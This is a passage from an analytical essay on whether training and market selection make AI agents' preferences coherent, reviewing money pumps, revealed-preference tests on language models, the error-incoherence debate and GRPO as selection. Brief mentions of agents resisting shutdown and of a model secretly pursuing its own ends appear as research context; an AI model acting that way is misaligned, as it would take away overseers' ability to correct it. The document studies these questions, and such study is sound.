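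Yudkowsky's other main example does not involve circular preferences. A hospital administrator who cares only about saving as many lives as possible can spend $1 million on a liver transplant that saves one life, or $100,000 on a dialysis machine that saves three. If ten such machines would each save three lives, buying the transplant instead saves 29 fewer people. More generally, unless the administrator's choices all fit a single price per life, spending the same money differently would save more people (setting aside options too large for the budget).

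Commenters who doubt that money pumps arise in nature tend to overlook this kind of loss. It is probably the more important kind for AI agents, which can easily spend an afternoon undoing a design decision they made that morning. But it can be harder to notice than a pump. To spot the hospital's mistake, someone has to compare two spending decisions, perhaps made months apart by different departments. An unnoticed loss can still affect selection if it lowers total results, but the signal is much weaker.

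### Patches

An agent can avoid most of these losses without becoming coherent. Suppose the storage agent also follows a rule never to return to a plan it has left. It pays $1 for plan B and $1 for plan C, refuses to go back to plan A, and keeps $98. Its preferences are still circular, but it loses $2 instead of $99.

Foresight also prevents the loss. If the agent knows that three offers are coming and that refusing one ends the series, it can reason backwards. It would accept the third offer, so accepting the second would leave it on plan A and $3 poorer. It prefers plan B at $1 to that, so it will refuse the second offer. It therefore pays only $1 and ends up with plan B, which is an improvement by its own standards.

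Patches work less well against someone trying to get around them. A broker could make a trivial change to plan A and offer it as new. *A centipede for intransitive preferrers* (Rabinowicz 2001) describes decision problems in which backward reasoning itself leads an agent with circular preferences into self-defeating choices. Gustafsson likewise argues that foresight blocks only the standard pump. Crude rules can also rule out good choices, since the storage agent would refuse plan A even if its price halved.

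Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, suggest that people avoid confidence tricks mostly through simple habits, such as ignoring unsolicited offers. They also describe which errors a market corrects. A bidder who offers too much and wins has a reason to bid less next time, but one who offers too much and still loses has paid nothing and has no reason to change. Some human inconsistencies do survive repeated trading when nobody exploits them.

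Training against inconsistency may also produce only local fixes. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) predicts that a language model trained against Dutch books (sets of bets that guarantee a loss) up to some level of complexity will become coherent on new cases up to that level but not on cases one level higher. It also proves that ordinary text prediction, even done perfectly, leaves a model incoherent across contexts, such as when a user asks the same question in another language.

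### What coherence costs

Bales lists three drawbacks of making a system immune to exploitation. Developers could have put the effort into something else, such as making the system better at finance. Checking for consistency takes computation. And if an incoherent AI system designs its own successor, making the successor coherent means dropping at least one of the designer's preferences, so the successor may use resources on things the designer does not want.

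Coherence can require a very large amount of computation. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites a proof that for a large class of utility functions, no agent can feasibly compute choices that satisfy the axioms, so it has to approximate. Yudkowsky also accepts that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but adds that humans might not be able to see the remaining faults in a very capable machine.

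Developers may even want agents that violate some of the axioms. Thornley has proposed building agents with preferential gaps so that they don't resist being switched off. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proposes giving a shutdown instruction absolute priority over every other task, which violates continuity.

Whether coherence is worth its price depends on what a contradiction does to the work. A commenter on the essay *Agency and Coherence* compared a coherent agent that takes 1 unit of time per step with one that is incoherent on 1% of steps but needs only 0.99 units. The faster agent has a better than even chance of getting through 68 steps without a misstep, so it usually wins a race of up to that length. But customers who pay for finished work care more about how many tasks an agent completes correctly in a given time.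 On that measure, the coherent agent's advantage is:

| Effect of a misstep | 10-step task | 100-step task |
|---|---|---|
| Wastes its own step | 0% | 0% |
| Also undoes the previous step | about 1% | about 1% |
| Ruins the whole task, discovered at the end | 9% | 170% |

The example treats random slips as incoherence, and these are closer to error-incoherence than to circular preferences. Still, a small saving in time can fully offset the harm from incoherence when mistakes are easy to repair, but it makes no difference when a mistake causes an entire long task to fail.

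Bales also uses company boards to argue that becoming coherent is often not worthwhile. Majority voting can make a board prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, even if each member's preferences are consistent. Many boards vote this way despite fierce competition between firms, presumably because exploitation is rare or voting has other benefits. Bales calls this argument "handwavey", and boards can also work around the problem by refusing to reopen settled questions. He concludes that advanced AI will probably move closer to coherence than it otherwise would, mostly in common situations and where exploitation is a serious risk.

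### What a population would keep

*Agency and Coherence* gives a toy model of how selection might favor coherence even when nobody exploits incoherence. Each member of a population copies itself and has random reflexes, which turn one situation into another. Some members go round in circles, and others take wasteful detours. A few never double back, and if their reflexes lead to a situation that helps them reproduce, they leave more copies.

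Suppose food is two steps away. One replicator takes both steps, while another takes the first and then reverses it. Selection removes the second. A third takes both steps but would go round in circles in a flood, and there are no floods. It reproduces as well as the first, so selection doesn't remove it. The surviving population is coherent when getting food but could be incoherent in situations that never arise.

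This changes once some replicators can exploit others. The exploiters gain by creating the flood, so an inconsistency that was harmless becomes harmful. The essay notes that developers usually train machine learning models alone, where there is some pressure towards coherence but less than among rivals looking for weaknesses. The model leaves out the resources coherence requires and the possibility of patches, both of which would reduce the pressure further.

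### When the cost per round is large, small or zero

The cost of an inconsistency per round is roughly how often it comes up multiplied by how much it loses each time. Suppose an inconsistency appears in 1% of an assistant's tasks and wastes 5% of the value of each, and that copies grow in proportion to the value they deliver. The catch-up formula then gives:

| Conditions | Coherent variant's advantage per round | Rounds to draw level from 1 in 100 |
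|---|---|---|
| As described | 0.05% | about 9,200 |
| A patch cuts the waste to 0.5% of the task's value | 0.005% | about 92,000 |
| Each occurrence ruins its task | 1% | about 460 |
| An adversary triggers it in half of all tasks | 2.5% | about 180 |
| The situation never arises | 0 | never |
| Coherence adds 1% to running costs | about −0.95% | never |

Incoherence therefore puts a model at a large disadvantage when an adversary can find the inconsistency and exploit it repeatedly, or when one contradiction spoils a long piece of work and the buyer can tell. The disadvantage is small when the agent only wastes a little effort. There is none when the situation never comes up, when planning makes a preferential gap harmless, or when the loss falls on someone with no say in which model survives. Patches make incoherent systems much more useful and so weaken selection for coherence, in this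 example by a factor of ten.

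## Laboratory tests: how much models lose through inconsistency

The costs in the table above are invented. The best place to start looking for real figures is a set of tests that economists developed to check whether people's spending choices are consistent. Researchers have given the same tests to language models since 2023.

### Putting a price on inconsistency

Suppose a shopper spends $10 a week on apples and bread. In the first week apples cost $1 and loaves cost $2, and the shopper buys 2 apples and 4 loaves. In the second week the prices swap, and the shopper buys 4 apples and 2 loaves. Each week the shopper chose the $10 basket when the other week's basket would have cost only $8. If more food is better than less, no fixed set of tastes explains both choices.

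The economist Sydney Afriat proved that spending choices fit some stable utility function if and only if they contain no loop of this kind, however long. His critical cost efficiency index (CCEI) measures how serious the loops are. An analyst ignores every rejected basket that would have cost more than some fraction of the budget, then lowers that fraction until the loops disappear. The shopper's loop disappears once the fraction drops below 0.80, so the CCEI is 0.80. This means that under some utility function, the shopper never wasted more than 20% of a week's money. But 1 minus the CCEI is a ceiling on waste only under the most charitable guess about what the shopper wanted, and the waste could be larger when judged by the shopper's real goals.

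*The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (Echenique, Lee and Shum, 2011) instead calculated how much money a trader could extract from an inconsistent shopper. If the two sets of prices keep alternating, a trader can buy each basket in the week when it costs $8 and sell it to the shopper in the week when it costs $10. The trader makes $4 for every $20 the shopper spends, which gives a money pump index of 20%.

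The two measures can differ a lot. If one of the rejected baskets had cost $9.80 instead of $8, the CCEI would be 0.98, because ignoring that one comparison breaks the loop. The trader would still make $2.20 on $20, or 11%. Andrews (2026) notes in *Revealed Rationality* that the CCEI can even be a perfect 1 when there is a loop, if a rejected basket cost exactly as much as the chosen one (randomly drawn prices avoid this). The money pump index detects every loop, but it can jump when a choice changes only slightly. Its mean and median are also impractical to compute for large datasets, as Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues showed in a comment on the original article.

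### How people score

*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) collects results from comparable experiments on people. The average CCEI ranged from 0.88 to 0.98 for decisions about risk, and from 0.86 to 0.97 for decisions about sharing money with someone else. Outside the laboratory, Echenique and colleagues found many violations in households' records of food purchases, but a trader could have earned very little by exploiting most of them. Allowing for errors in the records, they could not reject the hypothesis that the households were consistent.

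Some evidence links lower laboratory scores to real losses. In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) had a large sample of people each divide 25 budgets between two accounts. People who scored one standard deviation higher had 15–19% more household wealth, with income, education and family structure held constant. This difference changed little when the researchers also controlled for past income, risk tolerance and the results of a personality test.

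This is still a correlation, and something the controls missed could make people both richer and more consistent. If consistency caused the whole difference, and the difference built up evenly over 30 years, it would be worth about half a percent a year. That is small, but it would matter if it compounded for long enough.

### Budget tests on language models

In 2023, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, budget problems about risk, spending over time, sharing and food. According to Andrews, its average CCEI was above 0.997 in all four areas, higher than people's scores in comparable experiments. However, each problem involved only two goods and the number of budgets was limited, so the model had few chances to contradict itself.

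A model with a CCEI score of 0.997 wastes at most 0.3% of its budget through inconsistency. If all of this waste turned into lost copies, a perfectly consistent rival would gain 0.3% per round. Under the catch-up formula, a rival that started with 1 copy to the model's 99 would need about 1,500 rounds to draw even. If each round is a model release and there are four a year, that would take nearly 400 years. The true advantage is probably even smaller, because the CCEI reflects the worst loop in a set of choices and most choices may waste nothing.

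Wang and colleagues repeated the exercise on four newer models: OpenAI's GPT-4o (the November 2024 version), DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025), and two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. In the risk task, the model split 100 points between two accounts with different exchange rates. Only one account would pay out, and each was equally likely to be the one. In the sharing task, the model split 100 points between itself and a stranger. Each model did 100 runs of each task, with 25 budgets per run. The last column below shows the results of applying the catch-up formula to the risk scores.

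| Model | CCEI, risk | CCEI, sharing | Rounds for a perfectly consistent rival to draw level from 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.994 | over 9,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000 | 0.999 | over 9,000 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.980 | 0.994 | about 230 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.953 | 0.968 | about 95 |

The larger models contradicted themselves less, which is the opposite of what the hot mess hypothesis would suggest. This also leaves less inconsistency for selection to remove. A buyer might care about an inconsistency that costs Llama up to 5% of its budget, but GPT-4o's choices about risk are already almost entirely consistent.

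The small models' scores also depended on the format. In the main experiment, each model answered one budget at a time and could see its earlier answers. When Wang and colleagues put all 25 budgets into a single prompt, or offered a fixed menu of allocations, Llama and Qwen became less consistent. The single prompt made no difference to GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Giving the models a persona, such as an age or an occupation, had no significant effect on any model. But Andrews cites a 2025 experiment by Wen in which roles such as "economist" made choices substantially less consistent, so the effect of personas may depend on the model or the task.

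A program can also score highly just by following a simple, stable rule. One that always splits its points evenly has a perfect CCEI, and so does one that always puts everything into the account with the better exchange rate. Neither would suit a cautious investor who wanted a particular balance of risk and return, so a buyer might well drop such a program for reasons unrelated to coherence.

### Preferences that go round in circles

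Circular preferences like the storage agent's show up more directly when a model chooses between pairs of options. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, gave ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 gambles that psychologists had designed to draw inconsistent choices from people. One set runs in small steps from a 7 in 24 chance of $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. Someone comparing neighbouring gambles may ignore the slight difference in odds and take the bigger prize, but choose the better odds when comparing the first and last, which makes their preferences circular.

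The experiment produced 60,000 choices across six ways of writing the question. Of 600 statistical comparisons, only 11 gave substantial evidence of intransitive choice. All 11 came from the chat versions, which had gone through post-training, rather than the versions trained only to predict text.

The test measures how often a model picks each gamble over repeated trials. A model that picks at random passes, because every preference is then close to 50:50. The untrained versions may have passed partly because they had no clear preferences to contradict, so the results don't necessarily show that post-training makes models less coherent.

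*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) tested twelve models in June 2026. They included GPT-4o, Claude 4.5 Haiku, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and open-weight models with up to 70 billion weights. Each model had to choose between investment portfolios, described by expected return and risk, and answer with a single token (the unit of text a model produces in one step). None could reason before answering, so the results reflect something like a first reaction.

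No model preferred a portfolio with both a lower return and a higher risk. When they preferred A to B and B to C, every model except Claude 4.5 Haiku also preferred A to C in at least 95% of cases. Claude 4.5 Haiku did so in 86%.

The models did much worse when an irrelevant option appeared. Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others on return and risk, then measured how much the odds of choosing one original portfolio over the other changed. A score of 1 means the odds stayed the same. Scores ranged from 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.12 for Google's Gemma 4 31B, whose odds changed by a factor of about 15.

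That comparison penalizes decisive models more. Gemma 4's underlying preferences were roughly forty times as strong as Llama's on the test's scale, so the same relative disturbance moved its odds much further. A shift in the odds from 1,000:1 to 70:1 hardly ever changes what the model picks. The choice changes mainly when the two portfolios are about equally attractive, and the model then loses little by picking the wrong one.

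Most of the models also favoured one position in the list. When offered the same portfolio as both A and B, several chose the same letter almost every time. This does no harm when the options are identical. For their other tests, Buchanan and Foster presented each pair in both orders and cancelled out the effect, so the near-perfect transitivity scores do not reflect it. But an assistant choosing among real products sees only one order, which a seller may have arranged.

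Reasoning may remove some of the remaining inconsistency. Andrews cites Tak and colleagues (2026), who found widespread violations of the expected utility axioms in language models, but substantially fewer in models that used additional reasoning.

### More than one ranking

A model that answers inconsistently might have a single ranking plus some noise. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested this in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* on seven open-weight models, including DeepSeek-R1 14B, GPT-OSS 20B, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 35B. The models compared every pair of items from lists of 50, judging which of two jokes was funnier, which city had more people, which isotope had the longer half-life, and which person a runaway car should hit.

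If a model's choices reflect a single ranking plus noise, its preference between two options should be stronger the further apart they are in that ranking. A model that picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. Chawla and colleagues found departures from this pattern too large to be noise for nearly every combination of model and task. Models were significantly inconsistent even when the wording and order of presentation stayed the same. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred sacrificing the old woman to sacrificing the athlete.

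This need not conflict with the Llama experiment, where violations were rare but the tests were more lenient. If the model above picked A over C 60% of the time, it would pass both of Song and colleagues' tests, because it would still pick A more often than C, and a mixture of consistent rankings could produce all three figures.

Chawla and colleagues think such mixtures are common. They fitted a statistical model in which each answer follows one of several rankings, picked at random. For the car dilemmas, the effective number of rankings ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, and was 2.6 for people. These numbers are fairly rough. In trials on artificial data, the method worked well for up to four rankings but less well for five, and a few of the fits did not converge properly.

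The number of rankings a model mixes also doesn't depend in any simple way on its capability or the subject. Gemma 4 31B had a single ranking for people, cities and isotopes but about three for jokes, while Qwen 3.6 35B had one for jokes and nearly three for the car dilemmas. Some models had several rankings of half-lives, which are facts, so at least part of the mixing must come from ignorance rather than competing values.

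Mixed rankings matter to a buyer mainly when several answers are used in the same piece of work. Someone who asks once which joke is funnier gets an answer from one ranking and loses nothing. An agent that ranks suppliers one way in the morning and another way in the afternoon might cancel its own order. None of these experiments measured how often such conflicts happen.

### Betting against a model's probabilities

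Inconsistent beliefs can also cost money. Suppose a model assigns a 70% chance to one river being longer than another when asked in English, but 40% when asked in Russian. A trader can sell the model a bet on the claim at the higher price and buy it back at the lower one. With half a unit on each side, the trader makes 0.15 per unit staked, whichever river is longer.

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* reports such profits for four small models: Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights, and SmolLM3 with 3 billion. Within a single question format, the median guaranteed profit was at most 0.024 per unit staked, and for the two larger Qwen models it was practically zero. Between an English true/false format and a Russian yes/no format, the average profit was much higher:

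| Model | Average guaranteed profit per unit staked | Share of claims with a profit above 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.151 | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.021 | 4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.064 | 13% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 0.070 | 8% |

The 7-billion-weight model's losses came mostly from subjects it had not learned well. It was almost perfectly consistent about capital cities and people's ages, but comparing the heights of mountains or the lengths of rivers gave a median profit above 0.4. The near-zero results within one format are weak evidence of accuracy, because the model gave almost every answer a probability near 0% or 100%, and such answers can be consistent but wrong. A follow-up measurement suggested that this overconfidence accounted for at least part of the apparent improvement with size.

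These profits are far larger than the 0.2% of stakes available from another model's stock forecasts. But a trader can collect them only if the model takes both sides of the bet, in different languages, at its own stated prices. Very few deployed assistants do anything like that, and a person who asks in one language is harmed only if the answer is wrong.

Consistency and accuracy seem to be related, though. Andrews cites Paleka and colleagues (2025), who found that language models with more consistent forecasts were also more accurate. Buyers who select for accuracy might therefore also select for consistency, even if they never notice a contradiction.

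This kind of inconsistency can also disappear quickly under direct training. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, after ordinary training on facts, a trader could still make a median profit of 0.28 from the smallest Qwen model's contradictory answers about a claim and its negation. Adding a reward for accurate probabilities cut this to 0.12, and adding both the reward and a penalty for exploitable probabilities cut it to 0.0015. The two together also reduced profits between formats by almost two thirds, which the reward alone did not do, and they did not reduce accuracy on new facts. The penalty was unreliable without the reward. In some runs of an earlier experiment that used only the penalty, the model became consistent by giving every claim a probability of 50%, or by giving extreme probabilities that agreed with each other but had little to do with the truth. These results don't show whether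 developers reward anything similar in practice.

All of these tests lag behind the models people use. The newest frontier model tested is Claude 4.6 Sonnet, and it was tested without reasoning. Most of the others date from 2024 and 2025 or are small enough to run on a single machine. The better models in 2025 scored almost perfectly, which gives little reason to expect large losses on simple budgets today but is much weaker evidence about week-long projects.

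### How errors vary between attempts

Hägele and colleagues came closer to long projects by measuring error-incoherence instead of choices. They split the average error over repeated attempts at each question into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how much individual answers scatter around the average. For a set of questions,

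error-incoherence = sum of the variances ÷ sum of the errors

Error-incoherence is 0 if the model makes the same mistakes every time and 1 if its errors come entirely from variation between attempts. For example, suppose a coding agent passes a software test on 18 of 30 attempts, with a pass scored as 1 and a failure as 0. The average squared distance from a pass is 0.40. The average score is 0.60, so the squared bias is 0.16 and the variance is 0.24. Error-incoherence is 0.24 ÷ 0.40, or 0.60.

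The experiments took place in summer 2025 and covered Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 family. The tasks were answering multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairing real software, and answering questions about AI safety, such as how the model would respond to a plan to disconnect it. The researchers generally took at least 30 samples per question. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula based on probabilities, and two alternative versions gave similar results.

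Their most consistent finding, which held in every setting, was that error-incoherence was higher on questions where a model reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, so they also compared attempts at the same question. The longer half had clearly higher error-incoherence than the shorter half, with about the same accuracy.

*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* offers an explanation based on the questions rather than the models. For many questions, a short argument can make only one or two of the answers look plausible, while a long argument can support more of them. Longer attempts would then end in more varied answers no matter who was reasoning. This seems a fair objection to any claim about causes. But even if the correlation comes from the tasks, it is useful for deciding whether to give an agent a long task.

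Model size had a less regular effect. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors in every group of questions. On easy questions, their remaining errors also became more consistent, but on the hardest ones error-incoherence stayed level or rose, though this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Larger networks reduced their bias faster than their variance, apparently because they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

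*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argues that the original summary emphasised the wrong part of these results, since error-incoherence fell or stayed the same as models got larger in most comparisons. For example, it fell in four of five groups of questions for Google's Gemma 3 models. The critique adds that the bowl experiment reveals little about goals, because the small networks missed the target through lack of ability and had no competing goal.

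Averaging several attempts at a question reduces error-incoherence because it divides the variance by the number of attempts and leaves the bias unchanged. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this for o4-mini with groups of up to 32 attempts. If half of a model's error is variance, averaging eight attempts brings error-incoherence down to about 11%. This is a patch in the sense of the previous section, and it takes eight times as much computation. It does not work once an agent has acted, for example by sending an email or deleting a file. A larger reasoning budget also slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Claude Sonnet 4, but the effect was much smaller than the difference between naturally long and short attempts.

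### The dispute over the definition

The main objection is that this work measures the consistency of errors rather than the coherence of goals. The critique gives the example of a broken model that gives the same answer to everything, which would count as perfectly coherent. A model that almost never fails could get a very high error-incoherence score if its few failures were random, yet it might still be extremely good at pursuing a goal. A model that secretly worked towards its own ends would show up as bias only if the test happened to measure what it was after.

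The research team accepted part of this. One member agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for AI safety, especially for superintelligence. The member also acknowledged that the team had not studied how few errors models make, or whether the errors within one attempt are related.

The team then revised the paper and its blog post. The paper now calls its measure "error-incoherence", and the post describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as "inconsistent". The team also added a limitation, which is that the method needs tasks with a well-defined right answer and so reveals little about hidden or open-ended goals. Hägele and colleagues kept their broader conclusion that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a wrong goal, but they now call their results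 "a piece of evidence" for it. They make an exception for models that developers train towards a badly chosen target, where they expect consistent errors to dominate as the models improve.

The revised claims are reasonable, but the measure is still a poor guide to selection. On a single pass/fail test, error-incoherence always equals the pass rate. If an agent's pass rate improves from 20% to 80%, its error-incoherence therefore rises from 0.2 to 0.8, and no buyer would consider that rise a defect.

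Buyers might even prefer a model with higher error-incoherence. Suppose two coding agents each pass 60% of a company's tests. One always passes the same 60 tests out of 100 and always fails the other 40, so its error-incoherence is 0. The other has a 60% chance of passing each test on every attempt, so its error-incoherence is 0.6. If the company can check the results and retry the failures, the second agent passes about 94% of the tests within three attempts, while the first still passes 60%.

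## Training and automated search: many rounds, and what they reward

Most of the losses in the laboratory tests were small, but selection can remove a small loss if it acts often enough. It acts most often during training, when a model can go through thousands of rounds before any customer uses it.

### How many rounds there are

Text prediction involves the most updates. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report on two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives enough detail to estimate how many. The larger model trained on 33 trillion tokens in batches of at most 94.4 million, so it went through at least 350,000 updates. The smaller one went through at least 420,000. But these updates hardly count as selection, because text prediction involves no comparison between rivals.

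Reinforcement learning compares rival attempts. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the training of R1-Zero, a reasoning model that went straight from text prediction to reinforcement learning. The training took 10,400 updates, each based on 512 attempts (16 answers to each of 32 questions), for a total of about 5.3 million.

The meaning of "training step" varies between reports. In *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), which trained a model to use a search tool, one step collects 1,280 attempts and reuses them for 80 updates. R1-Zero's training generated 8,192 attempts at a time and spread them over 16 updates. A round of selection needs fresh variation, so counting fresh batches is stricter than counting updates. The table adds three 2026 runs on longer tasks. *TRACE* trained agents to find the causes of changes in data, *Long-MDR* trained a research agent that works with text and images, and *AgenticRoboRL*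 trained a planner for robots.

| Run | Batches of fresh attempts | Updates | Total attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 650 | 10,400 | 5.3 million |
| *Knowing When to Ask* | 500 | 40,000 | 640,000 |
| *TRACE* | 300 | 300 | 76,800 |
| *Long-MDR* | 25 | 50 | 12,800 |
| *AgenticRoboRL* | 6 | 206 | 2,304 |

Each release follows one or more runs like these, so training provides by far the most rounds, even on the stricter count. But the number is much lower for agents that do long tasks, because each attempt takes many steps and a lot of computing time. These are small research projects, and a large developer can run more rounds.

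The finished model may not go through this selection itself. For DeepSeek-V4, DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train more than ten specialists in subjects such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to imitate them. Any coherence the specialists had gained reached the final model through this imitation, called distillation. For each task, the final model learns mainly from the relevant specialist, and the formula for this stage doesn't compare its answers across subjects. If the coding and mathematics specialists had conflicting preferences, the final model could inherit both.

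### An update as selection among behaviours

R1-Zero's training method, called GRPO, has the model answer the same question 16 times. A program scores each answer and then calculates its advantage:

advantage = (score − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of about +1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. The update shifts the weights to make answers with a positive advantage more likely, in proportion to that advantage, and the others less likely.

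Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what happens to whole classes of similar answers under such updates. The result closely resembles the replicator equation, a standard model of natural selection:

growth rate of a behaviour's share = its fitness − the average fitness

Here a behaviour's fitness is its average advantage. Behaviours that do better than average spread, and the rest become rarer.

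GRPO changes the share of a rare behaviour more slowly than the replicator equation predicts. In the simplest case, with perfect scoring, the share b of bad answers shrinks at a rate proportional to b^1.5 × (1 − b)^1.5, whereas under a constant selective advantage the rate would be proportional to b × (1 − b). A good behaviour that starts at 1 in 10,000 needs about ten times as many updates to reach half of all answers as one that starts at 1 in 100. Under a constant advantage, it would need only twice as many. Removing the last faults is also slow, because late in training, cutting the fault rate to a tenth multiplies the total number of updates needed by about three, or by ten if the scoring sometimes rejects good answers. This model assumes that each class of answers can be adjusted separately, but in a real network the classes share weights, so training on common mistakes may also help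 with rare ones.

Rad and colleagues also examined faulty scoring. Its effect depends on the share of good answers that pass minus the share of bad answers that pass. If this difference is positive, scoring errors only slow learning. If it is zero, behaviour drifts, and if it is negative, the model gets worse. In their experiments with a small model on Python tasks, accuracy rose when the difference was positive and fell when it was negative, as predicted. By the same reasoning, a test that passes self-contradictory work as often as coherent work does not select for coherence, however accurately it measures something else.

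Unlike selection among models, selection by updates doesn't discard any models, because all the competing behaviours belong to one network. Comparing answers to the same question also removes the luck of getting an easy task. Developers don't have to wait for a better model to appear, although Rad and colleagues point out that an update can't reinforce a behaviour that never occurs.

The most important difference for coherence is that each attempt gets its own score. Suppose a model recommends one supplier in its first attempt and a rival in its second. If both recommendations are reasonable, both attempts can get full marks, even though they contradict each other. A contradiction can lower an attempt's score only if it occurs within that attempt and affects what the developer measures.

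GRPO indirectly pushes a model's attempts to become somewhat more alike. *CGL* (2026) argues that it raises the probability of successful actions most when they were already likely, so variety shrinks. Rad and colleagues similarly predict that, among equally successful approaches, the one most common at the start will displace the others. This could well reduce error-incoherence, but it doesn't make a model's preferences consistent with each other. If the storage agent's circular trades scored well, training would make it repeat them more reliably.

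### Small costs and noisy scores

Suppose an agent succeeds on about half its tasks, and a developer wants to know whether a habit of undoing its own work lowers that rate. The developer compares attempts with and without the habit. With n attempts in each group, the standard error of the difference in success rates is

√(0.5 ÷ n)

With 200 attempts per group, the standard error of the difference is 5 percentage points. A 10-point difference is then two standard errors, a common threshold for telling a real effect from noise. A 1-point difference needs 20,000 attempts per group to reach that threshold, because an effect one tenth as large takes a hundred times as many attempts. In either case, a true difference of exactly that size would pass the threshold only about half the time. Detecting it four times out of five takes about twice as many attempts.

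If half of all attempts showed the habit, R1-Zero's whole run would be enough to detect a drop of about 0.09 points by this standard. The equivalent figures are 0.7 points for *TRACE*, 1.8 points for *Long-MDR* and 4.2 points for *AgenticRoboRL*. Rarer habits are harder to detect. A contradiction that ruins 1 attempt in 1,000 would occur about 5,300 times in R1-Zero's training but only about 13 times in *Long-MDR*'s.

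A training update can push a model in the right direction before there is enough data to show statistically that the direction is right. But the noise that affects a statistical test also affects training. An attempt that contradicts itself may succeed by luck, and the update then reinforces the contradiction along with everything else in the attempt. As with growth rates that vary from round to round, the true effect outgrows the noise only over many updates, so training takes a long run to select against contradictions that slightly reduce the chance of success.

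A pass/fail score also carries very little information. It carries at most one bit on average, when success and failure are equally likely. At a 10% success rate it carries about 0.47 bits, and at 1% about 0.08. The length of the task makes no difference, so the score for a week-long task carries no more information than the score for a simple sum with the same success rate.

Sometimes the score has no effect. *AgenticRoboRL* gave its agent six attempts at each task. As is standard for this kind of training, the agent learned nothing when all six received the same score. That happens to about 3% of groups of six attempts when the success rate is 50%, and to about 74% when it is 95%, so most of the computation spent on nearly mastered tasks does not improve the model.

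However, long tasks can make incoherence much easier to detect. Suppose an agent would succeed half the time if it never contradicted itself, but at each step it has a 1% chance of a contradiction that ruins the task. On 10-step tasks its success rate is 45%, and showing that the fault matters takes about 870 attempts per group. On 100-step tasks its success rate is 18%, and about 16 attempts per group are enough. Training on long tasks therefore provides fewer rounds but much stronger selection against contradictions that ruin the work. A contradiction that only wastes a little effort doesn't change the score, because the attempt still succeeds.

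### Behaviour that nobody rewards

Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, measured what happens to a behaviour that doesn't affect the reward. They started with small models that had learned to admit when a solution had failed. They then trained the models to combine four numbers into an expression that equals a target, and rewarded only correct solutions. They repeated the same reinforcement learning 20 times, for 300 steps each time, and checked how often the models still admitted failure.

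In the main experiment, the share of problems solved ranged from 34% to 49% across runs. The share of failures that the model admitted ranged from 26% to 90%, with a standard deviation 3.9 times that of the share solved. The average share of failures admitted was 63%, compared with 68% before training, and ten runs ended above the starting level and ten below it. This variation in how often the model admitted failure looks much more like drift than selection.

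Tiny changes caused the differences. In one test, Feng and colleagues changed only how the computer grouped its calculations, which should make no difference in exact arithmetic. Rounding errors alone produced admission rates ranging from 19% to 85%. In another test, they restarted training ten times from the same halfway point and changed only the random sampling. The final rates ranged from 11% to 88% in the most extreme case, although the typical spread was much smaller.

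They also taught models a neutral phrase, "Thanks for the question." When the models had no rule for when to use it, its frequency after reinforcement learning ranged from 0% to 90% across runs. When a marker in the prompt determined whether to use it, 19 of 20 runs still followed the rule perfectly at the end. So behaviours vary when training leaves them loosely specified, and the spread in admissions doesn't come from anything special about admitting failure.

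Training can also suppress unrewarded behaviour that appears in failed attempts but didn't cause them to fail. Admissions occur only in failed attempts, so when a group contains both successes and failures, the update makes everything in the failures less likely, including the admissions. In a pilot with three pairs of runs, shielding the admissions from this effect raised their frequency by 19 percentage points on average. Training might also make a model less likely to notice its own contradictions if it does so mostly in attempts that are already going badly.

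None of these experiments measured coherence. The contrast was clearest in models with 1 to 1.5 billion weights, because the success rate also varied more between runs in larger models. Still, the experiments are good evidence that chance can determine a trait even after thousands of attempts if the reward does not depend on that trait.

### The dispute over what laboratories reward

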